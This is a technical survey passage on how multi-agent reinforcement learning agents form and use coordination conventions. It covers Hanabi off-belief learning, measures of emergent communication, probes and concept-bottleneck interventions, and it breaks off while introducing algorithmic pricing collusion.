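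### K-level reasoning and off-belief learning

Agents that rely on conventions to a controlled degree are useful for checking the measure. Two training methods try to produce such agents by building them up in levels.

The older idea is level-k reasoning. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a level-1 agent to be the best partner for an agent that takes random legal actions, then trained each later agent, up to level 5, to be the best partner for the level below it. A random agent's hints have no meaning beyond their literal content, so the level-1 agent has no convention to learn from them.

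Agents at higher levels can still develop conventions. When Cui and colleagues finished training each level before starting the next, the level-5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other seeds. Training all the levels at once cut the rate with agents from other seeds to 0.6%, because an agent cannot come to rely on the habits of a partner that keeps changing. A changing partner's actions also reveal less about hidden cards. A network that guessed those cards from the level-1 agent's actions did worse when the actions came from many stages of that agent's training than when they came only from the finished agent.

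Level 1 has a more basic weakness, which is that it expects its partner to go on acting at random. It gains nothing by giving a hint that the partner will not use, and it scored only about 4 points out of 25 with a copy of itself. *Off-belief learning*, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by making different assumptions about the past and the future. The agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but it expects everyone to follow the policy it is now learning, $\pi_1$, from this point on. The value of a situation is then

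$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done, $\tau$ is a full history that includes the hidden cards, and $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probability of each full history if $\pi_0$ had chosen the past actions. In Hanabi, the training goes as follows:

1. Train a belief network on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen.
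2. Let the new agent play. At each of its turns, use the belief network to draw a fictitious hand that fits its observations.
3. Carry out the agent's action in this fictitious game as well as in the real one, and let the partner reply in the fictitious game according to the current $\pi_1$.
4. Add the rewards from these two fictitious moves to the estimated value of the agent's next turn, and train the agent to predict the total.
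5. Once training has finished, use the result as $\pi_0$ for the next level.

Suppose that $\pi_0$ is random and that the partner in the real game hints "green" only when the green card is playable. The belief network draws the fictitious hand as if a random player had given the hint, so the card could be any green card out of view. Playing it will often fail in the fictitious game even if it would succeed in the real one, so the agent cannot learn that "green" means "playable". The agent still learns to give useful hints, because its future partner will act on what they literally reveal, and the result is optimal literal play.

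A small game shows the difference between the two methods. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for half a point. Agents trained in self-play use the light as a code, but separate runs can settle on opposite codes, so mixed pairs score either 10 or −10. A level-1 Alice in the older scheme expects Bob to act at random, so she ends the game for 1 point. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice would have used the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. Alice expects him to use what he sees, so she removes the barrier, and every pair scores 5.

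Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices, there is exactly one $\pi_1$, so in principle separate training runs cannot settle on different conventions. Their runs of the small game still began to diverge at higher levels, as errors in rare situations built up.

Hints gradually regain meaning at higher levels. Level-1 agents give hints that help their partner play. A level-2 agent interprets hints as if a level-1 agent had given them, so it can infer that a hinted card is more likely than average to be playable. Level-1 agents score 20.92 in self-play and level-4 agents score 24.10, with slightly lower scores in cross-play at both levels.

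### Gaps for people and agents

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for games between people on the website hanab.live, games from a 2017 experiment that paired people with three rule-based programs, simulated games among seven rule-based programs, and games in which off-belief agents played with copies of themselves. Differences of 0.1 in the table come from rounding.

| Players | Plays | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap (percentage points) |
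|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Humans with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
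| Off-belief level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The off-belief results are the best evidence that the measure works as intended. Each higher level chose plays that looked riskier on a literal reading, yet levels 2 to 5 all failed less often than level 1. Level 1's gap is small but reliably above zero. This is unsurprising because its partner is another trained agent that chooses helpful hints, and so does not meet the second condition.

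The figure for the rule-based pairs is weak evidence about their hints, because almost 82% of their plays were certain to succeed and such plays contribute zero. Several of the programs deliberately hint at playable cards, so their choice of hint carries extra information, but four of the seven never play a card unless it is certain to succeed.

The human result needs a further check because the gap concerns what the partner's choices conveyed, and a player can benefit from a helpful partner without understanding the hints. Fukushima and colleagues therefore compared the card people chose with the other cards in their hand on the same turns. The card with the lowest predicted failure rate would have failed 15.6% of the time. The chosen card had a higher predicted failure rate but failed only 5.3% of the time, so people evidently chose cards based on something other than the literal odds.

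These players come from the hanab.live community, which teaches a written system of conventions, so the figure is probably towards the upper end for human play. They may also have used side information such as chat, which cannot be ruled out from the logs.

### The colour-hint rule and the finesse

Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation to find the conventions behind it. At level 5, most of the gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner has named its colour. On a literal reading of the hints, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. They make up 40.4% of the agent's plays, so they contribute about 16.3 points (0.404 × 40.3), or 75% of its total gap. At level 1, they make up 18.1% of plays and have a gap of only 1.0 point. Most of the gap's growth from level to level therefore comes from a single rule, that a colour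 hint marks a card as playable.

A message's meaning stays with the card on later turns, so the rule is not simply to play whatever the partner has just pointed out. Among the finer categories, the largest gaps at level 5, about 62 percentage points, were for cards known only by colour that the agent had held for at least one of its own turns before playing.

Players could signal playable cards by rank instead of colour, which makes the rule look like a convention. Hu and colleagues trained one test partner that signals playable cards mainly by rank and another that prefers colour. Between levels 1 and 4, off-belief agents' scores rose from 13.21 to 21.78 with the colour partner, but only from 10.83 to 14.46 with the rank partner. However, the choice of colour is less arbitrary than driving on the right, because every level derives from the one below it and the lowest starts from random play.

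People use the colour rule too, with almost the same gap (40.9), but they also have conventions that the agents lack. The hanab.live community's system comes from the H-Group, players who agree on their conventions at the beginning of a game and document them. In the H-Group's beginner's guide, a play clue promises that a card is playable, and a save clue protects a card from being discarded. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, when a connecting card is missing, players keep the promise by first looking for that card among their hinted cards. If it is not there, they play their unhinted cards blind, from left to right, which is called a *finesse*.

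For example, suppose the red stack is at 1 and a player knows that one of their cards is a 3. Their partner now hints that this card is red. A red 3 cannot be played before a red 2, so if the hint is a promise, the player must also hold the red 2. None of the hinted cards can be the red 2, so the player plays the leftmost unhinted card, even though no hint has directly revealed anything about it.

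Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which people played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about a different card. The predicted failure rate was 69.6%, but the actual rate was 5.7%. With rank hints included, people made 286 such plays in 425 games, and the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates was 57.9 percentage points. Level 5 made 55 such plays in 1,000 games, with a gap of 2.5 points and a confidence interval for the gap that includes zero.

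None of the five levels learned the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed starting policy may be unable to express a hint about one card that refers to another. The likely reason is how the levels build on each other. The colour rule can grow from level to level because even literal players tend to hint at useful cards. The finesse has no such starting point, because players have no reason to give the hint until their partners respond to it, and their partners have no reason to respond until players give it.

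The finesse is striking but rare. Its share of human plays multiplied by its gap is about 1.8 of the 26.2 percentage points, and about two-fifths of the 4.5-point difference between people and level 5. Fukushima and Puphal describe the human advantage as concentrated in such hints, which is true of the gap per play. People also have a much larger gap on cards with an older hint (16.8 against 6.4), and those cards make up 41% of their plays.

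Fukushima and Puphal also trained a network to imitate 1,700 human games. The network reproduced the colour rule but showed no positive gap when playing after a colour hint about a different card. However, they tested it with a level-5 partner, which does not use finesses, so even a person who knew the convention perfectly might have done no better.

### Blocking the conventions

Fukushima and Puphal blocked these conventions to find out how much level 5 depends on them. Whenever the agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program removed that play from the legal moves and the agent took its next-best action. They used the same 1,000 decks each time to compare scores deck by deck.

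Fukushima and Puphal first blocked all immediate responses to colour hints, for both players. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. The share of plays involving a card with an older hint rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 percentage points. They call this *rerouting*, meaning that the agents still treated a colour hint as a sign that a card was playable but acted on it later. The lower score is consistent with this delay.

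When they instead forbade playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the total gap shrank to 3.5 percentage points. The agents now had to wait until they also knew a card's rank, and about 40% of the actions that replaced the forbidden plays were discards. Under this ban, level 5 scored about 18.3, well below the 21.09 that level 1 scores in self-play. Level 1 learned to play without the convention, so agents retrained without it would presumably lose less than level 5 did.

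Blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, whether or not the play reflects a convention. Fukushima and Puphal therefore ran *frequency-matched controls*, which blocked random plays as often per game as a given situation arose. They used these controls for the eight narrower situations that contributed most to the gap. The largest accounts for 12.6% of level 5's plays and has a gap of 57 percentage points, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points. Random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27 points. The difference of 0.12 points is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

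Blocking the eight situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, no more than random blocking would have. Blocking them all together lowered it by 1.84 points. This difference would be expected if a blocked play can reappear in another situation that is still open. The total gap also fell by only a third, from 21.3 to 14.3 percentage points, because plays had moved to situations that remained open.

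The controls support this interpretation less firmly than the summary figures suggest. The most frequent random control blocked 3.8 plays per game, but the joint block triggered more often. Fukushima and Puphal extend the control curve in a straight line to estimate that random blocking at that rate would have accounted for about 1.03 of the 1.84 points. However, the effect of random disruption might grow faster than linearly, and only a random control at the higher rate would show whether it does. The controls also do not cover the two broad blocks, so some of the 2.03 and 5.77 points must be ordinary disruption. The direct evidence for rerouting is that the blocked plays reappeared.

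The gap measures how far a group of plays beats the literal odds, but how much the score drops without a convention depends on what the agents can do instead. A large gap therefore does not mean that a convention is important to the score. The measure also covers only plays, so a convention about which cards to keep, like the H-Group's save clues, may hardly affect it. A larger gap does not mean better play either, since the human pairs have a larger gap than Level 5 but average 18.5 points to Level 5's 24.16.

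### Why the gap does not identify a mechanism

Two programs can produce a large gap between predicted and actual failure rates without sharing a convention or predicting each other, if their rules happen to fit. Fukushima and colleagues paired a program that hints at playable cards with one that always plays the newest card the last hint touched. The predicted failure rate was 46.7% and the actual rate was 31.2%, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Neither program contains a model of the other, and the second would still play the hinted card if its partner hinted at random.

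People's results with AI partners also depended heavily on which program gave the hints. Two of the three programs, Full and Intentional, choose a hint by deciding what the person should do and predicting which hint will lead to it. The third, Outer, hints at playable cards when it can, without predicting how the person will react.

| AI partner | Predicted failure of the human's plays | Observed failure | Gap (percentage points) |
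|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference is not just due to who played with which program. The programs' hints differed in quality. Of the cards that Full pointed out, 57% were playable, compared with 44% for Outer.

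People seem to have read hints in much the same way whichever partner gave them. Their next action was a play after 57% of Full's hints and 60% of Outer's, but those plays failed 7.6% of the time with Full and 30.8% with Outer. Someone who anticipated each partner's behavior should have become more cautious with Outer. This looks more like a fixed habit of treating a hint as a signal to play, although the median participant played only two games and had little chance to learn how reliable a partner's hints were.

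The gap between how agents play and what their messages literally say cannot alone show whether they share a convention or anticipate each other's strategies. When a partner hints that a card is green, one player may play it because the two have agreed that "green" means "playable". Another may reason that hints are scarce and that the partner, who can see the card, would not have used one on it unless it was useful now. The gap is the same in both cases because the card, the outcome and the odds implied by the hint's literal meaning are the same.

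Human pairs who played only one game together, and whose members each appeared in at most two games, still had a gap of 22.1 percentage points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. They evidently did not need to learn each other's habits first. General reasoning about what a sensible partner would want might explain this for a simple colour hint. It is a poor explanation of the finesse, which relies on the missing card being the leftmost unhinted one, because the players could equally well have agreed to start from the right.

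Changing the partner gives a clearer answer for the off-belief agents. Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, whose colour hints do not signal that a card is playable. Level 5's plays immediately after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than two level-1 agents score together. Level 5 kept treating colour hints as a signal to play even though its partner did not use them that way, as an agent following a convention would. But a game allows only three lives, which gives level 5 few chances to discover the mismatch, so the result shows that it starts from the convention, not that it could never learn to abandon it.

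## Intervening on signals and internal representations

Pairing the level-5 Hanabi agent with a level-1 partner changed the source of its hints. Researchers can also change a signal before it reaches the receiver, or change the information about its partner in the receiver's network. If the receiver then acts differently while everything else stays the same, it was using that signal or information.

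An agent could be using a signal either as a cue for a fixed response or to predict what another agent will do. A driver can brake at a red light as a fixed response, without any view about what anyone else will do, but one who brakes because another car is drifting towards their lane is predicting that car's next move.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two parts. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Formally, a listener with policy $\pi$ and observation $o$ needs at least one message $m$ for which

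$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is an empty message and the distance compares the courses of play that the listener's policy would produce. A single message with a tiny effect is enough, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) accordingly calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand".

Lowe and colleagues tested both parts in a simple game between two agents whose interests overlap only partly. Each round, the agents see a pair of payoff tables, one for each of them, filled with new random numbers. They send each other one message and then act at the same time. The researchers measured *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It averaged 0.202 nats with two actions to choose from and 0.510 nats with four, compared with less than 0.01 for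 random messages. The recorded messages and actions therefore suggested that the agents had learned to announce their moves.

The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. These agents could not learn anything from each other's messages, but speaker consistency was 0.198 with two actions and 0.487 with four. Rewards hardly changed either (1.42 against 1.43 in the two-action game).

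This happened because the network computed the action and the message from the same hidden layer. For the agent to choose well, that layer has to separate situations that call for different actions, so almost any message computed from it will also vary with the action. In the two-action game, consistency was 0.171 even when the researchers did not train the message output, and it fell to 0.028 when they gave messages a separate network.

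To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. They hold a game fixed, go through every message the sender could have sent, and calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action. The value was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of two-action games and 97.9% of four-action games. Mutual information should be zero when a message has no effect, but the published minimums for the three sizes of game are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so the calculation seems to have added a constant. On average, the values exceeded that constant by only 0.022 nats with two actions and 0.005 with four.

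The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages. Separate networks trained to predict an agent's action were about as accurate without its message as with it, because the payoff tables already gave most of the information. An agent that messages barely influenced could therefore still have been anticipating its partner's actions from the payoffs alone.

High causal influence doesn't prove anticipation either. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes it as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, but a traffic light also has a very high causal influence on drivers, who may only be following a convention.

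Agents can also signal by moving. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader without a message channel. Pursuers that could not see their teammates settled into fixed roles, each always reaching the evader from the same relative angle, and they failed once their speed fell to about 80% of the evader's. Pursuers that could see each other still succeeded at half the evader's speed.

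Grupen also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's move and a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the sighted pursuers and at most 0.15 for the other strategies. Some of that mutual information may come from the pursuers all reacting to the same evader, so the difference in speed is better evidence that they responded to one another.

### Replacing one agent's action

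Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence for any action that a partner can observe. They ask how agent $j$'s choice would have changed if agent $k$ had acted differently in the same situation:

$$c = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\ \Big\Vert\ \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\right]$$

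Here $s^j$ is what agent $j$ observes, $a^k$ is the action agent $k$ took, and $\tilde a^k$ ranges over all the actions $k$ could have taken. The term on the left gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions after $k$'s actual action, and the sum on the right averages those probabilities over $k$'s possible actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

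Suppose robot X moves first in the corridor and robot Y sees the move. Y goes left with probability 0.9 if X went left, and with probability 0.1 if X went right. If X goes left half the time, Y goes left half the time on average. When X goes left, its influence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

By symmetry, the influence is the same when X goes right. The average over X's moves equals the mutual information between the two robots' actions in that situation, as Jaques and colleagues prove in general. It therefore depends on X's habits as well as on Y's reactions:

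| How often X goes left | Influence when X goes left | Influence when X goes right | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% of the time | 0.04 bits | 1.79 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Always | 0 | Never occurs | 0 |

Y reacts the same way in all three rows. If X always follows a keep-left rule, the measure is zero even though Y would still react to a departure from the rule. To measure how Y reacts, an experimenter should therefore draw the replacement actions with equal probability, whatever X would normally do.

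The calculation must also hold fixed everything else that affects Y's choice. Jaques and colleagues include the internal state of Y's network, so that traces of earlier events are not counted as an effect of X's latest move. The measure is therefore zero for two robots that merely follow the same signal at different times, which is an advantage over directed information.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents during training for influencing other agents. In one game, an agent with this reward walked only when it was heading for an apple. A second agent, which could not see the apple, changed its plans when the first one moved. The second agent may have been inferring where the first was going, or it may have learned that movement in that direction usually meant food. When agents rewarded for influence used a message channel, influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, so an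 average over a whole episode can hide the steps where influence was high.

In a further experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions so that it could estimate its influence on them without access to their networks. These predictions helped determine the training reward, but the policy did not receive them as input. A network can therefore contain an accurate predictor of its partners without having a partner model in the sense used here, which requires the agent to use the information when it acts.

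*MAGIC* (2026) extends the comparison beyond the next action. It replaces one agent's action, uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what follows, and compares the teammates' predicted futures. This captures delayed effects, but some of them may not involve a teammate's decisions. For example, a robot that parks in a doorway changes where its partner ends up even if the partner follows a fixed sequence of actions.

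### Decoding information about a partner

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The usual choice is a linear probe, which gives each possible answer $y$ a score and picks the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left(w_y^{\top} h + b_y\right)$$

where $h$ is the activity of a hidden layer and the weights $w_y$ and $b_y$ come from training the probe. The agent's own network does not change. A linear probe can do little calculation of its own, so its success suggests that the network has already put the information into a simple form.

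*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration in Simple Spread, with three agents and three landmarks. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained probes to predict each agent's final landmark. Probes trained on an agent's first hidden layer predicted its partners' final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for a random guess. Probes trained on the agent's raw observations or second hidden layer were less accurate, and those trained on its actions did no better than chance.

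A chance level of 33% is too low a baseline, however. In a successful episode the three agents end at different landmarks, so a probe that decoded only the agent's own destination could still guess a partner's correctly half the time. Accuracies in the upper part of the range are harder to explain this way, but they could still be a by-product. An agent that compares its own distance to each landmark with its partners' distances has also computed much of what is needed to predict where the partners will go.

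The same paper tested behaviour by pairing one trained agent with two programmed partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark. Agents trained with the standard method had developed favourite landmarks. In one run, one agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. When this agent was paired with the programmed partners, the team succeeded in 78% of episodes if the partners left the third landmark free, but in only 5% and 2% if they left one of the other two free. The agent kept going to the third landmark although it could see that a partner was already there.

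The 50–70% figures come from agents whose order was shuffled in every training episode, which prevented fixed roles. Matiisen and colleagues probed those agents because a probe for the standard ones could score well by always predicting the favourite. The shuffled agents did about as well with the programmed partners as with one another, so they did respond to where their partners were. The figures therefore don't show that the agents had information about their partners and failed to use it.

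Testing whether an agent uses the information that a probe can decode from its hidden layer requires an intervention. The experimenter could keep the observation fixed, shift the hidden layer's activations towards the pattern that the probe associates with "my partner is going to landmark 2", and check whether the agent now avoids landmark 2. If the agent's action stays the same, the information was present but didn't affect its choice.

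Mon-Williams and colleagues chose Overcooked because it creates what they call "collaborative pressure", meaning that an agent's best policy depends on hidden characteristics of its partner. Information about a partner's speed was much easier to decode when agents could influence their partner's job than when they could not. If this information were merely a by-product of sharing a kitchen, it should have been about as easy to decode in both cases. This suggests that training builds partner models where they are useful, although decoding alone cannot show how an agent acts on them.

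### Overwriting estimates about a teammate

Grupen built networks in which the experimenter can change such information directly. A *concept bottleneck policy* first turns its observation into estimates of facts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position, orientation and whether it is carrying soup. It then chooses an action from those estimates alone:

$$\hat{c} = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat{c})$$

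Training minimises $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$, where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $L_C$ penalises wrong estimates and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The agents scored as well as ordinary ones when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or below. To test whether an agent relies on an estimate, the experimenter overwrites it with another value, often zero, and measures how much reward the team loses.

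Grupen trained ten such policies on a cooking game in which either cook could make soup alone. In one team, one cook fetched the tomatoes and the other handled the dishes, and overwriting the cooks' estimates about each other made the score collapse. In another team, each cook worked on its own side of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not lower the score. Both teams delivered soup, so their scores without the intervention would not have revealed this difference. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, the intervention reduced every policy's score to nearly zero.

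A related test checks for idle agents. Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself, including its position. The score dropped sharply when both cooks were contributing, slightly when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace, and not at all when one cook stood still throughout.

Researchers also need to check the recordings when interpreting these losses, because two agents can lose reward together without having coordinated. In a game where agents pick apples and clean a river, one agent timed its trips by watching a second agent, whose cleaning made apples grow. Overwriting the first agent's estimates disrupted this timing, and it collided with a third agent that happened to be nearby, which reduced the rewards of both.

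When Grupen overwrote an agent's estimates about its cooking teammate one at a time, only overwriting orientation lowered the score. The score might have dropped because the agent had never seen a frozen orientation, so Grupen instead inserted the estimate that the agent produced most often in normal play. The score still fell. Agents retrained without the orientation concept relied instead on whether their teammate had soup. Grupen takes this as a sign of brittle, highly specialised conventions.

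There are two reasons for caution. First, a value that is common on its own may still be unusual given the teammate's actual position, and a cook that never appears to turn is unusual whatever direction it faces. Second, the exact numbers in the orientation estimate could encode other information. Grupen checked for this in the river-cleaning agents, not the cooks, by replacing the estimates with the true values. The score fell slightly, which suggests that those estimates carried some extra information.

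Even if orientation is the real cue, a cook may be using it to predict its teammate's next action, since a teammate facing the pot is probably about to put something in it. The cook could also have learned to fetch a dish whenever its teammate faces right, without predicting anything. Overwriting the orientation would disrupt both uses of the cue.

### Attention between roles

Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tries to read conventions from a network's design without building in concepts. The method needs a network with *attention*, which gives each teammate a weight that determines how much its features contribute to the agent's decision. In a StarCraft team with three roles, Hong averaged these weights over five seeds to form a *role-routing matrix*:

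| Agent | Weight on Strike (ranged attacker) | Weight on Vanguard (front line) | Weight on Support (healer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 | – | 0.435 |
| Support | 0.633 | 0.367 | – |

Hong describes this pattern as concentrated and specific to each role. The main evidence is the standard deviation of the entries, which is 0.246, compared with 0.055 for a similar matrix from networks without attention. However, the published entries give 0.246 only if the three diagonal cells, which are empty because no teammate shares the agent's own role, are counted as zeros. If every agent split its attention evenly between its two teammates, the same calculation would give 0.236. Without the diagonal, the standard deviation of the published averages is only 0.087.

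The averages are also close to even. Each is less than one standard deviation from 0.5, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.07 for Strike and 0.20 for the other two roles. With three seeds, Strike had appeared to favour Vanguard, but with five it favoured Support in four. Removing one layer of the network reversed the preference again. This variation is arguably more interesting than the averages, because a preference that changes with the seed could be part of an arbitrary convention. Pairing agents from seeds with opposite preferences would show whether their coordination depends on those preferences.

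Hong acknowledges that attention weights are not causal explanations, and also blanks out one teammate's features and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. The changes largely matched the attention weights, with a correlation of 0.976 after scaling each row and 0.655 before. This supports reading the weights as a rough guide to which teammate an agent relies on, but it does not show why the agent relies on that teammate. Support might attend to Strike to predict its next move, or because Strike is usually the unit that needs healing.

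### Disagreement between value estimates

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for trouble in what agents expect to earn. Their agents learn *Q-values*, estimates of the total future reward that follows each action. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total, so the researchers add up the differences between their best estimates:

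$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left|\,\max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a)\right|$$

If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, the difference is 80. A *Q-value gap* occurs when $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that about one starting position in ten would qualify. They called an episode a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% for randomly chosen starts.

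The gap often predicted failure. In Speaker–Listener, with a separate network for each agent, 11.4% of random starts with a gap failed, compared with 5.0% of all random starts. Combining the gap with a search for difficult starts raised the failure rate to 22.7%, compared with 10.8% for the search alone. But in Simple Spread, with three agents and a shared network, starts with a gap failed less often than others (3.4%). In a game about fighting zombies, where the starting position hardly affects the result, the gap made no useful difference. It was also unreliable for agents partway through training, whose value estimates were still poor.

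Many failures produced no gap at any step. With two agents in Simple Spread, this was true of 18.2% of failures when the agents had separate networks and 73.8% when they shared one. For example, when a robot that has learned to keep right meets one that has learned to keep left in the corridor, each expects a clean pass worth 10 points. The gap is therefore zero, but they collide. The measure misses failures caused by incompatible conventions when both agents are confident.

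A gap can also appear when neither agent is mistaken about its partner. In Speaker–Listener, only the speaker knows which landmark is the goal, so the two agents may reasonably expect different rewards. When agents share a network, the gap can come only from differences in what they observe.

Some starting positions are difficult for any team, so low reward doesn't always indicate poor coordination either. Gross and colleagues note this and compared the episodes they labeled failures with visible mistakes. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. The label therefore includes both coordination problems and other kinds of bad result.

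### Separating a fixed response from a prediction

None of these interventions alone can distinguish a shared convention from anticipation of a partner's strategy. Suppose a robot goes left whenever its partner flashes a left-hand light, and the partner always moves to the side it signals. Changing the light changes the robot's action, so the light's causal influence is high. A probe can decode the partner's next move from the robot's network, because the light predicts that move. Overwriting the robot's record of the light causes a collision. A robot that only follows a fixed rule can therefore produce all three results.

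Lowe and colleagues describe a situation that would separate shared conventions from anticipation, although they use it to make a different point. One agent always truthfully announces its next action, and the payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to the same announcement can change too. An agent with a fixed response to each message would often reply wrongly, but one that uses the message to predict its partner's action and then works out the best reply from the payoffs would do well even with payoffs it had never seen. The meaning of the message may still be a convention, but the second agent uses it to predict what its partner will do.

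The same idea gives each test the extra condition it needs:

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What would also have to hold for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a message or a partner's action | The agent responds to it | The response changes when the same expected move calls for a different reply |
| Probing a hidden layer | Information about the partner is present | Altering that information changes the action while the observation stays the same |
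| Overwriting a concept | The agent relies on that estimate | The concept is the partner's next move or goal, and visible cues stay as they were |
| Role routing | Some teammates' features carry more weight | The agent changes its action when a teammate's likely next move changes |
| Q-value gap | Failure is more likely from this start | Correcting what an agent expects of its partner prevents the failure |

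Matiisen and colleagues' test with programmed partners comes closest to meeting such a condition, because it changed where the partners were going without tampering with the trained agent's observations. Failing the test is good evidence that an agent has learned a fixed role, but passing is less conclusive, since an agent can find the free landmark by avoiding any that already has a partner near it.

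An experimenter could also keep the payoffs and change what the cue predicts, for example by introducing a partner that flashes left and then goes right. Both kinds of robot would fail at first, and only a robot that revises its predictions should recover. Recovering requires repeated encounters and some form of memory. Grupen's cooks had no memory, so they could not have learned during a game that a new teammate's orientation meant something different, however they were using it.

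## Forcing a deviation or freezing an opponent in competitive games

When agents' interests partly conflict, an agent may have an incentive to abandon a convention that works, which it would not have in a cooperative task. Suppose two shops sell similar goods at high prices. Each could earn more today by undercutting the other, yet neither does. Perhaps each expects the other to retaliate, or perhaps neither has discovered that undercutting pays. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can force one shop to cut its price and watch how the other responds. The experimenter can also freeze one shop's behaviour and see whether the other learns to take advantage of it.

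### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Economists speak of *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs arrive at it by themselves. In their main experiment, two sellers set prices at the same moment, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller $i$'s sales depend on both prices:

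$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. If the sellers met only once and both charged 1.47, the *Nash price*, neither could gain by changing its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.93, the *monopoly price*. The programs chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

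Each program used *Q-learning*. It kept a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and reaching situation $s'$, the program updated one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

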